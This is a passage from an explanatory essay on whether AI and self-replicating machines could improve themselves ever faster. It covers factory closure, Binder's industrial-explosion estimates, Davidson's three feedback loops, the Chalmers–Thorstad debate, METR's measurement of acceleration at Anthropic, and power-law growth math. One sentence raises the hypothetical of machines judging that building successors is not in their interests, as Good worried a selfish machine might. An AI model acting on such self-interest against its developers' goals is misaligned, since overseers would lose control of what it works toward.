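Bringsjord's second argument is that human minds already belong to the higher class and AI does not. If true, this could be a more serious problem for the two-part definition, because some step in designing or building might always need a person. Chalmers sees little reason to believe this claim. Even if brains do use a process beyond ordinary computation, engineers might learn to build that process into machines.

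### Closure

Von Neumann supplied his machine with ready-made parts, but a real factory has to get its parts from somewhere. Self-copying can look very easy or very hard depending on what counts as a part. Freitas and Gilbreath's team considered a robot that reproduces just by putting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. This is easy because someone else has already done nearly all the work of building the second robot.

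Engineers use the term closure for the share of its own parts, materials and work that a system can supply for itself. Freitas and Merkle distinguish three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can make every material and part it needs, energy closure if it can power itself, and information closure if it can control the whole process. It also has to make enough of each part, and fast enough.

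Human-run industry shows that matter closure is possible. The factories of the United States can together make more factories. Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit came close to closure for a single product, turning iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations into finished cars. But people controlled every stage. Freitas and Merkle call an economy self-replicating even if people run it, whereas the two-part definition requires the machines to run it themselves.

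Early studies of manufacturing in space concluded that a system could make 90 to 96% of its own parts by mass, a share known as its closure. Engineers call the parts it must import "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that human bodies need but cannot make. At 96% closure, one ton of imported parts is enough for 25 tons of factory.

That is a large saving, but the last 4% still limits how fast the factory can grow. Suppose a 100-ton factory doubles in size every year. It needs 4 tons of imports in the first year and about 2,000 tons in the tenth. If the supplier can send only 4 tons a year, the factory can add only 100 tons a year, however good its robots are, so its growth is linear. The tenth of a design job that machines can't do sets a similar limit.

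The last few per cent of parts are the hardest for a factory to make for itself, because making one often requires others that it can't yet make. A factory that wants to make its own ball bearings, for example, needs a precision grinder. It then has to make the grinder's parts, and some of those may need another machine.

Chips are the worst case. Freitas and Merkle quote the observation that making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment, and they put the ratio of machine to product at roughly 35,000 to one. A small factory that adds a chip plant avoids importing a few ounces of chips but has to build tons of delicate machinery. Importing the chips is much better because they are light and easy to ship, but then the factory can't be independent.

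Ellery proposes building self-replicating machines without chips, using electric motors, 3D-printed parts and vacuum tubes, which served as switches in computers before transistors. This makes closure much easier, but it limits computing power because tubes are far bigger and slower than transistors. A mining robot might manage with tubes, but a loop meant to produce better and better computers needs chips.

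### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought together a team at the University of Santa Clara to study a lunar factory that could copy itself. The plan begins with a 100-ton "seed" that rockets deliver to the Moon. Paving robots melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig up soil, and a chemical plant extracts the useful elements. Other machines turn these into parts and assemble the parts into more machinery, all under a roof of solar cells. Once established, the factory can expand, build a second factory or make products.

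The seed would be 120 metres across when set up, need 1.7 megawatts of power, and take a year to copy itself. After ten years of doubling, it would have grown about a thousandfold, to the scale of a 2-gigawatt power station.

The team assumed both the mass and the replication time. A hundred tons was roughly what NASA could hope to land on the Moon, and earlier studies had used similar figures. The study is therefore not evidence that a factory could copy itself in a year, although people sometimes read it that way.

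Freitas and Merkle explain that the team aimed for 100% closure for materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily for information. People could run the factory by remote control from Earth, or even live in it. The team reached its goal for materials on paper, partly by removing exotic elements from the design. The seed included a 7-ton plant for making chips. To prove closure for parts, the team would have needed to list every part in the seed, down to the screws and springs, and show that the factory could make them all within the year.

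Freitas and Merkle illustrate the appeal of replication with an earlier working group's example of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-ton plant that can't copy itself would need 6,000 years. If the plant and all its copies could each make one copy a year, there would be 4,096 plants after twelve years, and together they could finish the job in another eighteen months.

Human designers would still have designed better versions of the lunar factory. Freitas and Gilbreath write that later factories could be improved "by remote design and control". A later proposal, quoted in Fabbaloo's *3D Printing the Key to the Solar System* (2016), starts with simple machines that can't make all their own parts. Each generation builds a more advanced one, so the system moves towards full closure without making an exact copy of itself.

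The machines people have built are much simpler. Freitas and Merkle's survey covers a great many proposals and a "smattering of good engineering results". They count self-replicating robots made from Lego among the successes. These robots start with ready-made pieces, so they are much closer to the robot with the fuse than to the lunar factory.

### Factories in 2026

Robotic arms work in many factories, including some that make other robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers produced about 570,000 arms in 2025, but output doubles only about every eight years. Output of humanoid robots doubles every six months, though from a base of only about 16,000 in 2025. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

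Some factories run for long periods with nobody on the floor. Since the early 2000s, robots at FANUC, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots, have made robot parts for weeks at a time without staff. The industry calls this "lights-out" manufacturing because robots can work in the dark. People still order the materials, repair the machines and set up the line for each new product.

Chip plants are highly automated as well. Vehicles on overhead tracks carry the silicon wafers between machines, and people mostly keep away because they shed dust. But engineers still have to maintain the equipment, track down defects and introduce each new manufacturing process. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs tens of thousands of people, and its suppliers employ many more. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Each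 weighs well over 100 tons, more than NASA's entire lunar seed.

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. The growth comes from both better designs and more chips. People still did much of the work of making the chips, the machines that print them and the buildings that house them, so the figure doesn't measure automated production.

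Like chips, robot components limit how many machines can be built. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each component with the number that a humanoid needs. The tightest limit came from precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. If every reducer went to humanoids, world output would be enough for about 500,000 a year, which is still 30 times the number made in 2025. This limit should also be easier to raise than a limit on chips, because makers of reducers work to tolerances of micrometres, while chipmakers work in nanometres.

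A new robot factory could be ready in six to nine months in China if cost didn't matter, but would take two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 people would be needed to build them, and another 40,000 to 120,000 to work in them. The estimate mostly leaves out the possibility that robots could do these jobs. That would speed up production, but only after people had made the first few waves of robots.

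Blake Elias suggests considering what would happen if every person disappeared. Data centres would rust, factories would stop, and driverless cars would run low on charge with nobody to help them. By that test, production in 2026 was far from automatic, even where factory floors had few workers.

### How fast could automated industry double?

Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that industry could double in size about once a year if machines took over all of the work. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost.

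Binder starts with US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A steelmaker needs ore, electricity and furnaces, for example, and a furnace maker needs steel. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry uses. With these figures one can calculate how fast the whole set of industries could expand if it put its output back into expansion. (The method for finding the maximum rate is also von Neumann's.)

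Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories would have no workers. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remaining investment replaces things that have worn out. If factories could make robots and chips to do the work, they could put far more of their output into growth. Binder gives several versions of the estimate.

| Assumption | Doubling time of physical output |
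|---|---|
| Nearly everything goes into growth | About 1 year |
| The same, with delays for construction | Well under 2 years |
| Only half of output goes into growth | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs for the alternatives | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

All of these estimates use American production methods from 2017 and assume no new technology. They describe an economy that is already automated. Growth would be slower during the transition because so few robots would exist at the start, and Binder expects total output to take several years to double the first time.

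*The industrial explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar figure. In the first stage of the explosion, AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the whole physical system can copy itself about once a year with existing physical technology. The third stage relies on nanotechnology, machines that build things on a very small scale. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world* covers the case for doubling times as short as a week.

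Living things can multiply faster than a factory that doubles every week. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out that two fruit flies can become about 200 adults in eight days, each with a working brain. They add that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, as a chip can, and that flexible computing power might take longer to grow. The flies show that very fast replication is physically possible, but not that anyone knows how to do it with chips.

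The appearance of the one-year figure in all three places is weaker support than it seems, because NASA's team assumed it. Binder calculated it from economic data, so Binder's estimate is the most useful of the estimates for judging what existing industry could do.

After the United States mobilised in the Second World War, its output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, according to Denain and Rivière, doubling about every eight months. So an industry can grow faster than the economy in Binder's calculation. But the aircraft makers could take over car factories, materials and workers from elsewhere. Binder's calculation has no such outside source, because everything in it has to grow at once.

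Full automation is probably the weakest assumption. Binder argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. This is a reasonable argument about control, but it doesn't establish how soon robots could repair a lithography machine or find out why a batch of chips has failed. Davidson and colleagues, who also take these possibilities seriously, note that robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

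Binder argues that a few leftover jobs wouldn't matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job machines had taken over could move to the remaining tasks. If production doubled every year, a 20-fold increase would take a little over four years. Binder expects machines to have learned the last tasks by then. If they hadn't, growth would again depend on the supply of people, much as a factory at 95% closure depends on its supplier.

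Like a robot workshop that can't change its own plans, Binder's economy makes more machines but not better ones, so it grows exponentially. Binder thinks the assumption of unchanging technology would fail within a few doublings, once AI minds vastly outnumbered human ones.

### Software and the three loops

Software is a special case because copying it costs almost nothing, so production consists of training the next model and running it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading model takes about three months, and some improvements made after the main training run take much less time.

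An AI model still can't make the chips it runs on. Freitas and Merkle treat computer viruses as proof that artificial systems can have complete information closure, meaning that they contain all the information they need to replicate, since a virus copies itself without any human control. But a virus spreads only through computers that people have built and plugged in. An AI system that trains its successor likewise depends on chips supplied from outside, which are "vitamin parts", the term for components that a self-replicating machine needs but can't make.

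Davidson and colleagues therefore separate three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and ways of making them, factories run by people make the chips, and the chips support more capable AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories, starting with mining the raw materials.

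| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone keeps speeding up | Room to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | All research on chips and chipmaking equipment | Many months, to adapt factories and print new chips | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
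| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Years, to build a factory | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten, using energy captured on Earth |

The last column measures computing power, adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. All the numbers are very rough, as Davidson and colleagues stress. The odds also leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

The delays in the chip technology loop come mostly from the time it takes to make enough chips. A factory can start to print a new design within weeks, but one good chip doesn't change much. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about once a year, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already existed would take around a year.

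They expect AI to automate the loops in the order of the table. AI companies can watch their own researchers work and generate whatever training data they need. Chip engineers work elsewhere, often learn directly from senior colleagues, and have to test their ideas in physical experiments. Chip production also requires a huge range of manual work, so it probably comes last.

The production loop is the slowest, but it is also the most likely to keep speeding up, because production can grow just by repetition. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as there are enough materials, and any improvement in the robots makes the next doubling faster. Software can't improve this way, because a thousand copies of a program are no better than the original. The copies have to find new ideas, which may become harder to find.

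These feedback loops can also combine. Davidson and colleagues call runaway improvement in software alone a software intelligence explosion. If it includes chip technology, they call it an AI-technology explosion, and if it also includes chip production, a full-stack explosion. Only the full-stack version clearly meets the two-part definition. In a software explosion, machines would design and train their successors on chips made by people. In an AI-technology explosion, machines would also design the chips, but people would still build and run the factories.

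If a software loop slows down, new chips could speed it up again by providing more computing power. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software rapidly improves by a factor of about a thousand before progress slows. Progress later picks up again, slowly at first, as AI takes over chip design and robots take over mining, factory work and building the factories' machines.

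## Why would each generation arrive sooner than the last?

Writers who expect generations of machines to arrive faster and faster mostly rely on some version of Good's argument from 1965. It has four premises:

1. Machines make the next generation of machines.
2. A better machine is a better designer, or a faster one.
3. A better designer makes a larger improvement, and a faster designer finishes sooner.
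4. Nothing stops the process from repeating.

If all four premises are true, each generation brings a larger gain than the last, or arrives sooner, or both. In late 2026 the first was only partly true, because people still chose the research questions and ran the chip factories. The second had more support, because newer models are clearly better at the coding part of design. Models made gains in Anthropic's training-code test, and Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest and least-specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

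The third premise is the first questionable one. A better designer would improve a given machine by more than a worse designer could, but each generation has to improve on itself, and its makers have already used the improvements that were easy to find.

### Larger gains and shorter rounds

"Each gain is larger" and "each round is shorter" are separate claims, though people often treat them as one. Suppose engineers move an AI designer to chips that are twice as fast. It produces the same successor in half the time, so the round is shorter but the gain is unchanged. Now suppose a cleverer designer runs on the old chips and, with the same amount of work, finds a design that its predecessor would have missed. The gain is larger, but the round takes just as long.

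Chalmers calls runaway growth in intelligence an intelligence explosion and runaway growth in speed a speed explosion, and points out that either could happen without the other. To illustrate how little speed might achieve alone, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. A fast designer shortens each round of design only if it can find the next improvement.

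Vinge claimed that machines would create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale," and he supported this with an analogy to evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations even faster would bring a similar jump in speed.

This is a reason to expect one big speed-up when machines take over from people, but not much of a reason to expect the machines' tenth round to be shorter than their ninth. Chalmers's argument has the same gap. He expects machines to improve quickly because they will run on hardware much faster than brains, but that only makes the machines' rounds shorter than ours. The rounds will keep shrinking only if the designers keep getting faster, as they do in Solomonoff's schedule.

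Chalmers describes a case in which each machine takes two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four calendar years. Chalmers doesn't think the laws of physics would let this continue without limit, and his main argument doesn't depend on it.

### The proportionality assumption

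In Chalmers's main argument, machines progress in equal steps from one slightly more intelligent than any human to one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Suppose human intelligence is 1, and the best machine people can design has an intelligence of 1.1. Chalmers assumes that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. The new machine is 10% more intelligent than people, so it can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than the best people can design, with an intelligence of at least 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, so after *n* generations intelligence is at least 1.1 to the power *n*.

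Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial one in the argument. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which gains shrink more slowly.

| Generations completed | Every gain is 10% | Gains halve: 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%... | Gains of 10% divided by the generation number: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%... |
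|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

With steady gains, capability passes 100 times the human level in the 49th generation. With halving gains, it never exceeds about 1.21 times the human level. In the last column, capability grows without limit but takes about 620 generations to double. All three series begin with the same 10% gain, so a first success at self-improvement gives almost no evidence of which one is under way.

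Chalmers notes that the assumption would be enough even if it held for only one type of machine and for only a hundred generations or so. It could also be about an ability other than intelligence, as long as more of that ability brings proportionately more ability to create machines that have it. Chalmers suggests programming as a candidate.

If each generation's gain is proportionate to its ability, the gain stays at a fixed percentage, such as 10% a round. If every round also takes the same time, say two years, the result is ordinary exponential growth. The growth rate rises only if the gains are more than proportionate or the rounds get shorter.

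Chalmers thinks the gains might well be more than proportionate. As evidence, he says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing produced the computer while the average person produced "nothing of importance".

On the fourth premise, Chalmers lists disasters, shortages of resources and deliberate prevention among what could stop the repetition, but he thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation. People might decide not to build such machines. The machines might also work out that creating successors is not in their interests, much as Good had worried that a selfish machine wouldn't design its own replacement.

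### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives the fullest reply to Chalmers in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. Even exponential growth is often too slow for that. At 2% a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

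Thorstad first argues that very few things grow this fast for this long, so anyone who predicts such growth needs strong evidence that it will happen, beyond showing that it is physically possible. Chalmers had put a burden on both sides, asking opponents to say which step of the argument fails. Thorstad's objection is fair against a prediction of long, rapid growth. It has much less force against the claim that the next few generations will each arrive somewhat sooner, because that claim is not extraordinary.

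**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Research on chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

One reply is that AI researchers might escape the problem. Thorstad concedes that machines are better at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, which is part of what slows people down, but the easy ideas are gone for machines too. A better reply is that the number of researchers can also grow. Moore's law continued through that eighteen-fold decline because the industry kept adding research effort. In an automated loop, the machines supply the extra effort themselves, so the outcome depends on whether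 their effort grows faster than the problems get harder, which has to be measured. Thorstad acknowledges that several models used to support an intelligence explosion already account for ideas getting harder to find.

**Bottlenecks.** Thorstad applies Amdahl's law to the design work and also to the physical steps of mining materials, building chip plants and generating power. These steps are unlikely to all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

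According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic also accepts that even recursively improving AI couldn't learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades. That example doesn't weaken the acceleration argument, because making a better computer doesn't require a drug trial. It does require chip plants, and Thorstad is right that they will slow the loop down. But rounds can still become shorter until they take almost as little time as their slowest step.

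**Physical limits.** The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across and produce a lot of heat, and a new plant costs billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet obstacles like these eventually, and growth to slow while engineers look for a way round them. Chalmers accepts that limits exist but thinks human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near them, since it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had just reached the maximum. They disagree about how far away the limits are. Circuits are near one of them, but we can't infer from that how much better the software could be.

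**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and few people would say they have.

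This may be the most interesting of the five objections, but it depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had anticipated this difficulty, writing that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He thought the measure should match our ordinary sense of what counts as much more intelligent, but that sense is too vague for us to choose between Elo and odds.

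Thorstad invites defenders to produce a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a good candidate. It is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. It rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Thorstad could still ask whether a model with twice the time horizon is twice as good at designing its successor, and nobody has shown that it is.

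Thorstad is also convincing about Turing. One person at one moment can't establish a rule that has to hold for dozens of generations, and Turing was working at the very start of computing, when there were still many easy discoveries to make. Using him as an example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, Thorstad says, but couldn't have designed a computer.

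Thorstad then turns to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets the speed of improvement equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom suggests that AI systems have been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Since each doubling adds more units than the last, recalcitrance must have been falling. If machines then add their own growing effort, growth becomes faster than exponential.

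Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant. For hardware, the effort behind each doubling rose eighteen-fold. This corrects Bostrom's history but weakens the conclusion less than Thorstad suggests. A doubling in 2014 added more than a million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, so even with eighteen times the effort, the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 50,000. To show that recalcitrance rose, Thorstad needs his other claim, that intelligence doesn't grow in step with transistors. This dispute therefore also depends on the choice of scale.

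Thorstad shows that neither philosopher has established that the gains will continue, but he doesn't show that they will stop. Both sides argued mostly from analogies and the history of other technologies, because when Thorstad wrote there was little direct evidence from AI systems that help make AI systems.

### Has progress sped up?

From August to October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, as detailed in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

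METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| What METR estimated | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
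|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

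Faster progress supports the argument only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. It thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

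Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

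Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. That reading is much harder to defend when unreleased internal models are included.

The underlying gain in research labour may be far larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Suppose computing power and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model weights the two equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or ninefold. Cotra allows a range of four to nine, then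 raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

Kwa (2026), who also works at METR, estimated the effect of coding agents from the amount of code Anthropic's engineers produce. If they now produce eight times as much code, and each line is as good as the ones people wrote before 2025, then standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

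Cotra's calculation also uses Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find, which means AI has to help more each year just to hold progress at its new pace. If AI's help grows quickly enough, each speedup leads to another, and Cotra says that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR measured only a single doubling of the pace, which fits a one-time jump about as well as it fits the start of runaway acceleration.

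Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a plausible cause of a one-time jump. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability at around the time developers introduced these models. On the fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, progress was linear. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks, though it also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A new training method can speed up progress for a few years without AI systems doing any of the research.

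METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. The threshold marks a level of concern about automated research, and crossing it doesn't mean that research now happens without people.

### The time between generations

Release dates should be the most direct evidence of whether each generation arrives sooner than the last. OpenAI and Anthropic both number their main generations.

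| Generations | Months between releases |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 15 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 15 or fewer |
| Claude 1 to Claude 2 | 4 |
| Claude 2 to Claude 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 to Claude 4 | 14 |

OpenAI's intervals have become shorter since GPT-4, but the latest is about as long as the first. Anthropic's have become longer. Neither list shows the steady shortening that the argument implies.

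These numbers are weak evidence either way, because a company decides what to call its models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 within about six months of Claude 4, and both were improvements that it could have numbered as a new generation. The relevant date for the loop is when a model starts to help with its successor, and a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

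It is easier to measure how long a fixed gain takes. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the time horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024, doubling roughly every seven months, and has since grown about tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months. The essay predicts a slower pace again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets, because developers can increase spending on it very quickly only while that share is small.

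A falling doubling time could come from larger gains per round, shorter rounds or both, and METR's index has the same ambiguity. Twice as much progress in a year might mean that Anthropic trained twice as many successive models, or the same number with twice the improvement in each. Judging by release dates, larger gains seem at least as likely as shorter rounds.

### What is the "self" that improves?

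If progress has sped up, it may have done so only on some kinds of work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that METR relied on benchmarks with answers a program can check. Developers train models on this sort of task by rewarding text that leads to a correct answer. Salvaggio doesn't deny that models have improved a great deal at coding and mathematics as a result, but this improvement doesn't show that they are getting better at the other abilities they would need to make better successors.

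Salvaggio then questions what "self" means in self-improvement. A person or program has to supply a signal that one version of a model is better than another, and each automated loop works only as well as the signal that replaces human judgement. Agents with the same training may also settle on the same ideas. He compares this to a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker, where each pass adds more noise.

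The objection about the word itself is not very damaging. When one machine designs and builds another, no single self needs to persist, just as none does in a family. The point about signals is stronger. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 that gave agents research questions from papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results without seeing the papers, and the papers' human authors graded the work. The agents handled the engineering but failed badly at the rest. They kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed instead of starting again with different ones. Anthropic's agents had done much better in the supervision project, where people had written the scoring rules.

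In Chalmers's terms, Salvaggio doubts that coding ability is the right kind of ability for an explosion. A better coder may write better training code without being any better at choosing what to train. The argument works only if the ability that improves is the one that limits the next round. At the start of a loop, that ability may well be coding, in which case progress speeds up. Once coding takes little effort, judgement becomes the limit, and further acceleration depends on whether machines get better at that too.

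## Which kinds of growth reach infinity in a finite time?

A quantity reaches infinity in a finite time only if its growth speeds up enough as it gets larger. The required speedup can be calculated exactly if growth is continuous, meaning that each tiny gain in capability immediately helps with the next. Real machines improve in steps, and a singularity is harder to reach when each step takes time, but most models with a mathematical singularity treat growth as continuous.

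### The power-law equation

The most common model has a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

*A* is capability, and dA/dt is the speed at which it is growing at a given moment. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, *p*, measures how strongly capability affects its own growth. If *p* is 0, it has no effect. If *p* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of growth, and if *p* is 2, doubling capability makes growth four times as fast. (Ord writes this exponent as *r*, a letter that other writers use for the returns to research, which is a different number.)

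For any *p* except 1, the solution is:

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

where A₀ is the starting value. When *p* is below 1, the amount in square brackets keeps growing, and *A* grows roughly as a power of time. When *p* is above 1, the amount in brackets shrinks, and *A* goes to infinity as it reaches zero. This happens at time A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1)). When *p* is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt).

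The table starts with *A* = 1 and *k* = 0.5 a year, so every curve begins by growing at 50% a year.

| *p* | Type of growth | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 1.50 | 3.5 | 6 | Never |
| 0.5 | Like the square of time | 1.56 | 5.1 | 12 | Never |
| 0.9 | Like the tenth power of time | 1.63 | 9.3 | 58 | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 12.2 | 148 | Never |
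| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 1.67 | 17.8 | 1,024 | Year 20 |
| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 1.78 | – | – | Year 4 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2.00 | – | – | Year 2 |

After one year, the curves for 0.9 and 1.1 are less than 3% apart, though only one of them has a singularity.

The threshold is at *p* = 1 because each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. With *p* = 2, the first doubling takes a year, the next half a year, the next a quarter, and so on, for a total of two years. With *p* = 1.1, the first takes 1.34 years and each later one is about 7% shorter, so infinitely many doublings still fit into 20 years. With *p* = 1, every doubling takes 1.39 years, so the total has no limit.

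Exponential growth therefore has no singularity, however fast it is. A quantity that started at 1 and doubled every second would still be finite after a year, though it would have more than nine million digits. Growth with a singularity can also be slow. With *p* = 1.1 and *k* = 0.01, capability takes a thousand years to become infinite. After the first century it has grown 2.9-fold, while an exponential with the same start has grown 2.7-fold. So we can't tell whether to expect fast progress soon just from knowing that a curve has a singularity. Ord points out that AI could be dangerous just by making research ten times faster, which would produce a decade of progress each year without changing the shape of the curve.

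Some economists have argued that *p* must be 1, which gives exponential growth. Sandberg discusses a 2007 paper by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who asked which exponents allow a plausible history of knowledge. They ruled out values above 1 because knowledge would become infinite at a future date, and values below 1 because knowledge would have started from zero at some past date. (In the table, the curve for 0.9 was at zero 20 years before the start, a mirror image of the curve for 1.1.) Sandberg objects that nobody should expect such a simple model to hold for all time. An equation that fails in 2100 could still be the best guide to the years before 2050.

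The equation doesn't need to hold exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* proves that if growth is always at least kA^p, for some *p* above 1, capability becomes infinite no later than the date in the formula. It also considers a cap on electrical power, which rules out a singularity if, at a fixed level of power, growth is at most proportional to capability. If growth rises more steeply than that, a cap on power alone doesn't rule one out, because the equations allow each unit of power to bring ever larger gains.

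### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) modelled what would happen once machines could do computer science. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when only humans work on reducing it. In his model, the cost halves every two years once artificial researchers match the human ones in total capacity.

Ord's four-year halving schedule is a simpler version, in which machines do all the research. It follows the same pattern as *p* = 2.

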